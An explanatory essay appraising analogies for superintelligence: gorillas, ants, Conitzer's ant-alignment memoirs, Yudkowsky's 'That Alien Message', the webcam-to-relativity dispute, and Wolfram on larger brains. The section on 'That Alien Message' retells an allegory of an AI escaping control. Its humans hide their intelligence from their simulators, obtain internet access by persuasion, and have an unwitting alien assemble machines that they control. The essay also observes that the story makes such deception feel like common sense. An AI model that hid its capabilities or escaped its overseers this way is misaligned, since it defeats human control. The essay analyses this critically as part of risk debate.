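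Barnett also thought the usual comparisons leave out how AI systems are made. Developers train them on human data, inspect them, select among them and shape them to do jobs that humans now do. He expected such systems to share many of our concepts and to live among us as workers and even friends. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), likewise object that utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

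The criticism of selective choice also applies to gorillas. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, pigs and rats too, but we keep dogs as pets, raise pigs for slaughter, and have tried for centuries to get rid of rats without success. Dogs and pigs depend on human decisions as much as gorillas do, so Bostrom's strict conclusion would still hold if he had used them, though perhaps not if he had used rats. The choice of animal mainly affects how listeners imagine the machine using its power, and a comparison with dogs would reassure them much more.

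Several readers defended analogies against Barnett. One argued that few people are strong abstract thinkers and that most need something concrete. He suggested that writers who offer an analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain which is more accurate. Barnett and another reader more or less did this when they compared AI to chimpanzees and retrievers. The reader pointed out that humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and that each took a long time. Barnett answered that researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees selectively, whereas training selects AI systems for good behaviour, which makes them more like dogs. They didn't settle which animal was the better comparison, but they reached the more useful question of how reliably a selection process produces the character that the selectors want.

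Another reader pointed out that Barnett had used a comparison himself when he wrote that AIs would be "born directly into our society", which suggests children. Barnett replied, fairly, that he had labelled that passage as a picture and not an argument. The more careful writers who use the gorilla comparison treat it the same way. Carlsmith calls it an intuition pump (a device for drawing out a reaction to a case) and says it is very far from airtight, but he still often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

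Barnett would accept an analogy as evidence if someone collected all the relevant cases instead of picking a favourite. For the gorilla analogy, that would mean examining many pairs of species that live together and differ in intelligence. Judging by the leopards and the mice, the rule that the more intelligent species takes control would often be wrong.

### Which abilities gave humans their power

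In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), the essayist Mike Brock criticizes the animal comparison, which he had tired of hearing on podcasts. He grants that the gorilla helps listeners picture helplessness, but argues that it doesn't show which capacities would make us helpless before a machine. Showing that would require explaining what the machine could accomplish and how its accomplishments would become power over people who may resist. He says speakers instead slide from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", as if intelligence were a single quantity and more of it were enough for each step.

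Brock is right about the picture, but some writers do supply what he asks for. Carlsmith avoids relying on the word "intelligence" and names tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. For each task, we can ask whether a machine does it better than the best humans, and what its owner or the machine itself would gain.

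Gorillas are at our mercy partly because we can make rifles, chainsaws and roads, but no single human could invent and produce any of these from nothing. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's power does come from intelligence, but mostly that of other people, who shared what they learned and so let knowledge accumulate.

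Brains alone don't seem to explain human power, because much of it came long after the brains did. People much like us lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. They had fire and spears, and they settled most of the world in that time. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, therefore goes too far when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But we have had the power to wipe out gorillas or spare them for only a small fraction of our history.

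Bostrom recognises the role of accumulation in his book, where he says that our "modest" advantage in general intelligence led to language, technology and complex societies, and then compounded as each generation built on the last. A gorilla brought up in a university library would not become an engineer, so better brains were necessary, but they were not enough. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore contribute a great deal to human work and still be far from able to overpower a society.

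Yudkowsky answered a more sweeping version of this objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that most human intelligence is in our civilisation and not in our brains. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the board game Go. Humans had built up knowledge of the game through a vast stock of recorded games and generations of masters teaching students, and even the most talented person couldn't have reinvented it alone. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, surpassed all this knowledge after playing against itself for three days.

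This shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge that humans need. But Go is unusually favourable, because the rules are fixed and known, and a program can play millions of games and be certain who won each one. Someone who wants to know whether a new drug works has to give it to patients and wait. Problems like this can take much longer to solve than Go, even if, as Yudkowsky thinks, no sharp line separates Go from the problems that humans solve in general.

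Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's argument more than his own. Yudkowsky says that a person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He adds that a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people in 1517 had the same brains as we do and lacked only the knowledge accumulated since then.

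In a debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling to argue that machines would shoot ahead of humans as humans had shot ahead of other apes. He became less convinced when he looked at the details, because a sharp cultural shift had helped humans pull ahead and nothing like it would happen when we train AIs. One reason to agree with him is that humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing, while a language model starts with much of that knowledge.

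The culture objection is also less reassuring because AI systems start with humanity's written knowledge. Grace guesses that they will be better than humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge isn't written down, though. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes having the products of a culture from taking part in handing it on, and a system trained on books has only the products. Grace adds that a person's power depends on whether society employs them, pays them and lets them own things, and people could refuse all of this to machines. So the culture objection counts heavily against the story of one brilliant machine that gains control over everyone by thinking, but much less against a large population of machines that pool their discoveries faster than we do. The large population is also the closer parallel to what happened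 to the gorillas.

### Ants, seen from above and from below

Comparing humans to ants implies a wider gap than comparing them to gorillas. The ant comparison often comes up when someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with us instead of killing us, and someone else replies that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) took up this reply by estimating what it would cost to employ ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. She estimates that they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5 a day, and that they would be even more useful inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers.

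Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. If we could, even "leave the house and we won't poison you" would be a deal worth making. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Grace concedes that the comparison also fails in a way that is worse for us, because ants can do things we can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything we do. We might then have nothing left to trade. Still, ants don't support the usual suggestion that weakness alone makes a creature useless.

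In Grace's essay, as in most uses of the comparison, the reader is a human looking down at ants. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, puts the reader in the ants' position. Its subject is alignment, which here means getting an AI to do what we would want by our own concepts. Conitzer wants to show that a superintelligence would have options we could never have thought of, but no human can give an example of one. So he supposes that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs by seven of these humans, each serving under a different arrangement.

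| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| They build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and learn nothing else. | A disease destroys colonies, and no human has ever studied disease. |
| They seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony. | They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. |
| They do the usual tasks and study science in their free time. | They identify a deadly fungus, but go on building bridges. |
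| They may give the ants information but not act. | They can report where food is, but can't explain infection. |
| They may act on their science, in ways that ants would recognise. | They lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal is forbidden, and many colonies collapse. |
| They may do anything that leaves the anthill as it is. | They fill planet after planet with humans who guard the ants, while the ants stay on Earth. |
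| They do what ants would want if ants understood what humans understand. | A council debates the matter, and engineers fly some ants at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies grow quickly. |

In the usual version of the ant analogy, the ants die because humans are powerful and don't care about them. In Conitzer's version, most of the humans serve the ants faithfully, but colonies still collapse because the ants can only conceive of help with bridges and predators. Readers know that the colony needs an antifungal, but no ant could ask for one or notice that the humans were withholding it.

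Writers on AI often warn that a machine told to make paperclips might turn everything into paperclips. Readers understand this mistake at once and feel that the machine's makers should have foreseen it. The ants, by contrast, couldn't have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suspects that our own mistakes with a superintelligence would be more like the ants', and that we might never know what had happened to us. By the time the council is considering space travel, it isn't clear that there is a right answer for it to find, because an ant that could form an opinion about spaceships would hardly be an ant any more.

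Conitzer admits that parts of the story are absurd. Ants could never have arranged any of this, and humans and ants both evolved, while AI is our own creation. These differences matter little here, because he only wants to know what success would look like if someone achieved it. A more important difference is that humans can have a general idea of things they don't understand. A patient who knows no pharmacology can understand the sentence "this drug will cure you, though I can't explain how", and can accept or refuse. Unlike the ants, we could therefore ask a superintelligence for kinds of help we can't imagine, although we would have to trust what it told us about the results.

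Conitzer also considers the idea that people, with enough time and help, could come to understand anything important that a superintelligence knew. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and points to quantum physics, which we still have no good intuitive understanding of after a century. The example can also be used against him, since engineers have used quantum physics to build lasers and computer chips without that intuition. He suspects, too, that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, perhaps one vastly better than us at engineering but not at everything. The comparison with ants would not fit such a machine.

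### What the reader learns about the mind

Both comparisons are most useful for explaining how a superintelligence would relate to us, especially in terms of power. The gorilla comparison conveys in a sentence that a species can lose control of its future to another that doesn't hate it and seldom thinks about it. It is less clear how the stronger party would use its power, as the examples of dogs and pigs show.

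Comparisons with gorillas and ants convey that a capability gap can be very large, but the writer sets its size by choosing the animal, since nobody has measured how far ahead of us a superintelligence would be. Like Yudkowsky's line of intelligence, these comparisons rank minds without establishing the distances between them.

The gorilla analogy does little to show how a superintelligence might differ in kind from us, and it may even mislead. Humans play the superintelligence, so readers tend to imagine the machine with a human character. We clear forests because we want timber and farmland, and we protect gorillas partly because their faces remind us of ours. A machine might have nothing that corresponds to either motive. Conitzer's ant story works better because it shows how one mind can lack the concepts to understand another, but the superior minds in it are still human.

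Comparisons with gorillas and ants give no evidence about what, if anything, a superintelligence would feel. Because the stronger party in each pair is human, and humans have experiences, a reader may assume without noticing that the machine has them too. Conitzer admits that his analogy becomes especially strained if the AI has no first-person perspective. Brock similarly writes that a machine's resistance to being switched off doesn't prove that anything inside it fears death, though the machine would look to most of us like a frightened animal.

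## "That Alien Message": a thought experiment about speed and evidence

People who compare us with gorillas or ants ask us to imagine a mind whose thoughts we couldn't follow. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the superior minds are human, and the reader can follow everything they do. Yudkowsky wanted to persuade readers that a fast mind could achieve a great deal before its makers noticed anything and, more controversially, that a clever one could learn much more than we do from the same evidence.

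### The story

On an Earth much like ours, gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. One person in a thousand has Einstein's potential, instead of one in a million, and children learn calculus in the sixth grade. One night, stars begin changing one at a time, every 1.005 seconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, and their signals are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth.

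People record the changes as ones and zeros. The digits fall into groups of 32, each made up of four groups of 8. After almost five hours, at digit 16,385, the sequence starts again with small differences, as it would if a picture 512 dots wide had reached its second row. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, leaving 256 rows and 4,194,304 digits, or half a megabyte.

After physicists and cryptographers study this one grid for ten years, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a flat projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224.

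Then a second grid arrives. Within 128 digits, the scientists can see that it fits the five-dimensional theory, with the objects slightly moved, and looks nothing like what the leading automata would produce. The third grid arrives ten years later, and its information about acceleration leads to a major correction. The fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

Yudkowsky interrupts the story here to give his moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. When the story resumes, thousands of years have passed and the grids plainly show tentacled creatures moving objects and making signs, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The scientists infer that the aliens are rather dim, with Einsteins about as able as Earth's undergraduates, and that our universe is a simulation on an alien computer. Humanity decides to hide its intelligence and plan an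 escape.

A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. Most people are now frozen, and a crew of nine geniuses runs the planet. Over many generations the crew works out the aliens' psychology, persuades them to provide internet access, and reads their physics papers, learning more from the experiments than the aliens had. It solves the alien counterpart of protein folding in about a century. Finally it pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines that humans control. By then the aliens have been talking to humanity for three days of their time, which is half a billion years on Earth.

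The aliens represent AI researchers, and the humans represent the AI. Yudkowsky never states this outright, and one early reader spent half the story wondering what the point was. An animated version appeared in 2024, with a script by Arthur Frost that Yudkowsky reviewed. It keeps the plot and makes the information easier to picture. The first four grids contain about sixteen million digits, and a planet of geniuses has forty years to find the simplest explanation for them.

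### Playing the part of the machine

A reader cast as an ant learns that something far above it is going on, but by design can't learn what. Yudkowsky's reader sees each step of the escape from the inside, and none of the steps requires a thought that no human could have. The humans win because there are many of them, they have plenty of time, and they are patient. In Bostrom's terms they are a speed superintelligence and a collective one, with only a little extra quality from gene selection. (Yudkowsky has every powerful AI on this Earth melt its own hardware, and admits that he needs this to keep flesh-and-blood people in the story.)

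The change of position also affects how the reader judges secrecy. A machine that pretends to be stupid for three days and then takes over a laboratory would terrify the aliens, but to the humans it seems like common sense, because the beings who can switch them off are like clumsy children. A reader who had assumed that only a malicious AI would deceive its makers has now sided with characters who deceive theirs.

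But as in the gorilla comparison, humans play the machine and have human motives. They want to go on living and don't trust strangers with their fate, whereas a machine might be content to learn the word for "rock". Another early reader doubted that even humans would turn on their simulators and thought we would happily cooperate. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the humans do to the aliens once they are free. The story makes it easy to imagine a fast mind escaping unnoticed, but leaves open whether it would want to.

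The humans also start with an advantage. One reader pointed out that they have studied the physical laws of their own world for centuries, and that they decode the grids by varying what they know. An AI that had seen only a few pictures would have no such knowledge to draw on. Another reader answered that an AI with internet access would have all of our knowledge. This is a good reply about real systems, but it doesn't apply to a machine that has only a webcam.

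### A year's thinking in 53 minutes

A mind that runs 10,000 times faster than ours does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes and a forty-year career's worth in about 35 hours. Fitting half a billion years into three days takes a much larger ratio, about 61 billion to one. At that rate, one alien second lasts about 1,900 years on Earth, and a new grid every ten Earth years is equivalent to a video with about 190 frames per alien second.

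| Speed-up | Time for a year's thinking | How long one second seems | How long a one-year drug trial seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 10,000 years |
| 1 million | 32 seconds | 12 days | 1 million years |
| 61 billion | Half a millisecond | 1,900 years | 61 billion years |

Nobody has given a reason to expect a speed ratio as large as the one in the last row. Computer chips run through their cycles about ten million times faster than neurons fire, but a chip needs a great many cycles to do anything that resembles a thought. The plot would work with a smaller ratio. In the animated version, a million years on Earth take about three hours for the aliens, a ratio of about 3 billion to one, and the aliens lose just as badly.

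Bostrom uses the same device on a smaller scale in his 2014 book. He asks you to imagine that your mind runs 10,000 times faster than normal and a friend with an ordinary brain drops a teacup. You watch the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours while your friend's face slowly takes on a look of dismay, and you have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes at that speed.

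The teacup example shows how dull the physical world would be for such a mind, which the story mostly hides. Bostrom suggests that fast minds would prefer to deal with digital objects and with one another. Even then, they would have to wait, because light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, this would seem like 18 hours, roughly as long as the journey takes us by plane.

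The last column of the table matters most for judging what speed can do, because even the fastest mind has to wait for the patients in a drug trial. The humans in the story face the same limit, so they read the aliens' papers instead of deducing everything, and they need someone to mix the vials. Speed also doesn't improve the quality of thought. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Yudkowsky's story avoids this problem because the minds it speeds up are Einsteins.

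### Three frames of a falling apple

In stating his moral, Yudkowsky imagines a "Bayesian" superintelligence with a webcam. Such a mind assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them correctly with each new observation. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, though it might still prefer Newton's theory, in which masses attract each other. If it saw a bent blade of grass, it might think of general relativity from the first frame.

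In Yudkowsky's argument, each additional binary digit of data can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty perfectly chosen digits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of digits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, favours the shorter ones, and needs infinite computing power. One defender guessed that our best theories of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 digits. By this count, a single frame contains more than enough data to identify them.

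The count doesn't show whether the digits are relevant to the question. Yudkowsky himself says that a digit can't convey information about something it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist titotal, who examined the webcam claim at length in 2023, gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on. It would record an enormous file but reveal no more than a toy camera would.

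titotal begins by granting a good deal. Suppose the AI has somehow worked out how the image file is organised. In a second frame, if the apple has turned slightly, the marks near its centre have moved further than those near its edge. Some have vanished on one side and others have appeared on the other. Nothing like this has happened outside the red patch. From this the AI could infer that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would allow it to think about acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because a twenty-first frame of the same fall adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

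Constant downward acceleration could have many causes. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a fixed force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires a mass outside the picture that is 10^25 times heavier than anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away. An AI that prefers simple theories would be unlikely to start with that explanation. Even if it guessed that masses attract, it couldn't tell from a webcam whether the force weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all.

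Two falling apples would make Newton's theory look even less likely, because they drop side by side without visibly approaching each other. They do attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple roughly a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal makes the acceleration ten times too small, but the motion is invisible either way.) When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, he needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

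The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is smaller still. A standard measure of how strongly relativity matters near a planet is GM/Rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass, R its radius and c the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is about 7 parts in 10 billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest in the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. Relativity would change that distance by much less than the width of an atom, or about one sixty-millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help, because the AI would mistake such a small change in acceleration for the effect of a very slightly heavier Earth.

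Astronomers had much better evidence. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal writes 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers needed telescopes, long records and an eclipse to detect these effects.

The grass is no more useful as evidence. An AI could model the blades as thin sheets that stick together, and notice that they droop as if something pulled them down. But it wouldn't know their density, their weight or what holds them upright, and uncertainty about any one of these would hide the effect it was looking for.

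titotal had also asked readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and to think how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Near the end comes the admission that both were computer graphics. The apple was from an animation and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. The AI would have no way of knowing that its own pictures were any different. Some readers replied that somebody must have made the pictures, and that only certain kinds of universe produce people who make pictures of apples. This is a real clue, but a very indirect one, and a long way from the curvature of space and time.

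### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

The best reply to titotal is that Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would have general relativity in mind after three frames, not that the frames would confirm it. If the AI has guessed that attraction falls with the square of the distance, Newton's theory and Einstein's fit that guess equally well, so it can't use the pixels to choose between them and must go by which is simpler. We find Newton's simpler, but a mind that had explored curved geometry as thoroughly as we have explored flat geometry might not. Einstein was confident of his theory before the 1919 eclipse observations.

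titotal replied that Einstein's theory looks simple to someone who already knows how electricity, magnetism and light behave, as Einstein did, and that a machine with three pictures doesn't know this. The reader who had made the argument about simplicity then said that he wasn't defending the claim about three frames.

Whether the claim is true depends on what it means to consider a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could run, so it is "considering" a version of general relativity before anyone switches the camera on. The claim is true in that sense, but it would be true without any footage of the apple. For the claim to be interesting, the frames would have to make general relativity stand out from the other hypotheses, and titotal's arguments give strong reason to doubt that they would.

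One of the rival explanations on titotal's list, the spaceship hypothesis, does favour Yudkowsky. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the same idea, that someone in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from the acceleration of the box. A superintelligence that wrote down this hypothesis after three frames would have Einstein's starting idea, and perhaps the geometry as well. It still wouldn't know that light has the same speed for every observer, the fact that gave Einstein a reason to combine the idea with the geometry.

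A programmer defended the more modest claim that a patient alien, no cleverer than us, could get from raw data to a three-dimensional scene. Suppose it receives 1,572,864 bytes. It notices that they almost repeat every 3 bytes, and again every 1,024 triplets, so it arranges them in a grid 1,024 wide and 512 high with three values at each point. It then looks for short programs that would produce such a grid. Eventually it tries ray tracing, a way of drawing a scene by following lines from a viewpoint until they hit simple shapes. This takes some geometry but no physics, and a working version fits into 35 lines of code. A red ball above a green plane, with a bright ball for the sun, accounts for more of the data than flat patches of colour do. The alien adjusts the shapes until nothing improves, and then studies the data they don't explain. It might infer from faint coloured fringes, for instance,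 that the three values measure different kinds of light.

Critics answered that he had chosen each step because he knew where it led. They also pointed out that cameras usually store images in compressed or proprietary formats, which would be far harder to recognise than a plain grid. The format objection matters little for AI, since developers can supply the plain grid. A more serious objection is that you can find the structure in a file without learning what the file is about. An engineer's log of sensor readings may compress well, but nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether they are temperatures or distances.

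Even if the ray-tracing argument succeeds, it supports a step that titotal had already granted, from flat pictures to solid objects. It may even help titotal's case, since a ray tracer can draw a falling apple in so few lines of code partly because it leaves out gravity. The programmer left open whether the alien would ever get from optics to the rest of physics.

### The 1911 test

The webcam experiment requires a superintelligence, but Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar experiment for the machines we have. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

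The machine in this test would know much more than the one with the webcam. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had Riemann's curved geometry, and astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for half a century. Einstein had already argued that gravity should bend light. So the test mainly measures whether a machine can think of the theory when it already has most of the ingredients.

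In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make the kind of leap that gave Einstein a new theory. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws out the consequences of given premises, induction finds general rules in many examples, and abduction invents a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations for induction and couldn't have deduced the premises of a new theory, so he must have invented them, in what he called a jump. Yudkowsky and Zahavy agree that Einstein worked from very little data. Yudkowsky infers that a better mind could manage with even less, while Zahavy concludes that Einstein was doing something a language model is "structurally incapable" of.

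In a related version of the test, the cut-off is 1901 and the model has to come up with special relativity. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site, predicts that the model would fail because it would judge every new idea by the old physics it was trained on and would never give up absolute time. Einstein was trained on old physics too, so the argument needs another difference between him and the model. The essay suggests that he was driven by his own dissatisfaction with the existing theory, whereas a model works on whatever goal people give it.

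Several people have built models for experiments of this kind, according to a *Nature* report summarised in 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of puzzling experimental results and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Usually, though, it produced plausible period prose that contained no physics.

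This failure supports only weak conclusions. Hla's model is tiny beside the leading systems of 2026, with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He also gave it a lot of help. In one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he rewarded the model for working out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain particular observations, so it didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version had seen some text from after 1900, and Hla trained another without it. He trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from old books and newspapers, stopping just before special relativity.

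*Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that Nick Levine and his colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The programmer Simon Willison notes that they mention Hassabis's question as a research aim. This model can't answer it, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1931. 张 reports that the model could also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, presumably because some documents had the wrong date. A single misdated textbook could spoil the test even with a cut-off of 1911.

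An experiment on orbits by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues bears more directly on the dispute about the apple. They gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. The ray-tracing programmer had assumed that predicting data well and understanding it are usually the same, but this model found patterns in a great deal of relevant data and still missed the simple rule behind them. However, it was a specialised model and far from an ideal Bayesian.

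Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" already looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. Zahavy could count the proof as deduction. The framework is closer to the kind of jump he means, although humans set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

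Some researchers have avoided the problem of leaks from the future by inventing the laws of nature. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes how ARIA, a British government research agency, placed a system of cooperating AI agents called Albert in five virtual worlds, including one for physics and one for genetics. Each world had hidden laws quite unlike Earth's, so Albert couldn't have read about them. It had to find them by trial and error, much as the humans in Yudkowsky's story did with the laws of a five-dimensional universe, except that Albert could choose its own experiments. Its success depended heavily on the world and on which language model it used, but the newest models did much better than those of six months before.

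## Wolfram's question: what could a much larger brain think?

The humans in Yudkowsky's story have half a billion years to think, but each of them thinks much as we do. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who created the mathematical software Mathematica, tries to work out from the theory of computation what a brain with a thousand times as many neurons could think that ours can't. He tells no story and makes little use of comparisons with animals.

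### From neurons to words

Wolfram says that humans, with about 100 billion neurons, can combine words into an endless range of sentences, while cats, with about 100 million, can't. (His figure for cats is probably too low, since it is barely more than a house mouse has.) He asks what might become possible with 100 trillion.

His other starting number is 30,000, roughly the number of common words in a human language. Wolfram treats a word as a label for a concept, and a concept as a kind of compression. The word "rock" covers countless different images of rocks, and one person can use it to convey the concept to another whose brain stores rocks differently. If the size of our brains limits how many concepts we can handle, a larger brain might use millions of words.

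At ten words a day, a child learns 30,000 words in about eight years but would need about 270 years to learn a million. Wolfram expects that a vocabulary that large would require longer training and make speech faster but more rigid, as jargon already does among specialists. When one word replaces a whole phrase, the speaker can no longer adjust the meaning by changing part of the phrase. Working memory, which holds five to seven items in adults, would presumably grow too and allow more deeply nested sentences.

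The extra words might still be useless. We could name every pattern of cloud, but we don't because we have no use for the names. More concepts would make a mind more capable only if the world contains more regularities for them to capture. Wolfram thinks it does, based on his work on very simple programs.

### A rule you have to run

One of these programs, Rule 30, needs only squared paper. Start with a row of white squares and one black square. The colour of each square in the next row depends on three squares in the row above: the one directly above it and that square's two neighbours. If the upper-left square is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the upper-left square is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. With 1 for black, the first five rows are:

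```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues like coin tosses. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion squares are black. The obvious way to find the color of the billionth is to fill in about a billion times a billion squares in the rows above it.

Starting from a single black square, a rule that makes a square black whenever any of the three squares above it is black produces a solid triangle. We can calculate that the billionth row has 1,999,999,999 black squares without drawing the rows before it. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only general way to learn the outcome is to go through the steps.

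Even Rule 30 is partly predictable. From the third row on, every row begins 110, because the squares at the left edge depend only on those at the edge of the row above. So you know the first three squares of the billionth row without computing the rows before it. Wolfram calls this kind of regularity a pocket of computational reducibility, and he holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many. Brains depend on these pockets. Someone catching a ball predicts where it will land and ignores the air molecules it hits on the way.

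Wolfram hasn't proved that the middle column of Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether any method can find the nth square in fewer than about n steps. *Rule 30*, a page from the hobby project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, reports that even the simpler question of whether the column ever starts repeating is unsolved. Wolfram gives the digits of π as a cautionary example. Until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit without all the earlier ones, but then Simon Plouffe found a way, although the work still grows at least as fast as n.

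Wolfram expects irreducibility because of a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. Fifteen years after publishing *A New Kind of Science*, he argued that if Rule 30 computes at the same level as our brains, we can't predict what it will do with less computation than it uses itself.

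A weaker limit doesn't depend on the conjecture. If minds are programs, Turing's proof that no program can determine whether every program will stop already rules out a mind that has shortcuts for everything. The proof doesn't identify which of the problems we care about lack shortcuts, which is what we would most like to know to judge how much a larger brain could do.

### More pockets, but no way out

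Wolfram expects a larger brain to hold more of these regularities in mind at once and so to model the world more precisely. One of his examples is flying. People learned to control helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the task. A quadcopter has too many things for a person to adjust at the same time, but a larger brain might cope.

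A larger brain might also make a "grand analogy", such as applying an idea from relativity to evolution. That requires knowledge of more specialities than a brain of our size can hold. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) describes AI as already doing something like this. A mathematician has typically read hundreds of papers, while an AI has in effect read millions and can try out combinations of their results with little effort. He still thinks humans have to use their imagination to choose the questions.

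Wolfram also expects larger brains to handle operations on operations more easily. His programming language has a command called NestList, which applies any operation repeatedly. Starting from 1, for example, doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8. Ordinary languages have few verbs that act on other verbs. People who use his language tend to need months of working with specific cases before such a command feels natural, and then need time to absorb it before they can move to a higher level of abstraction.

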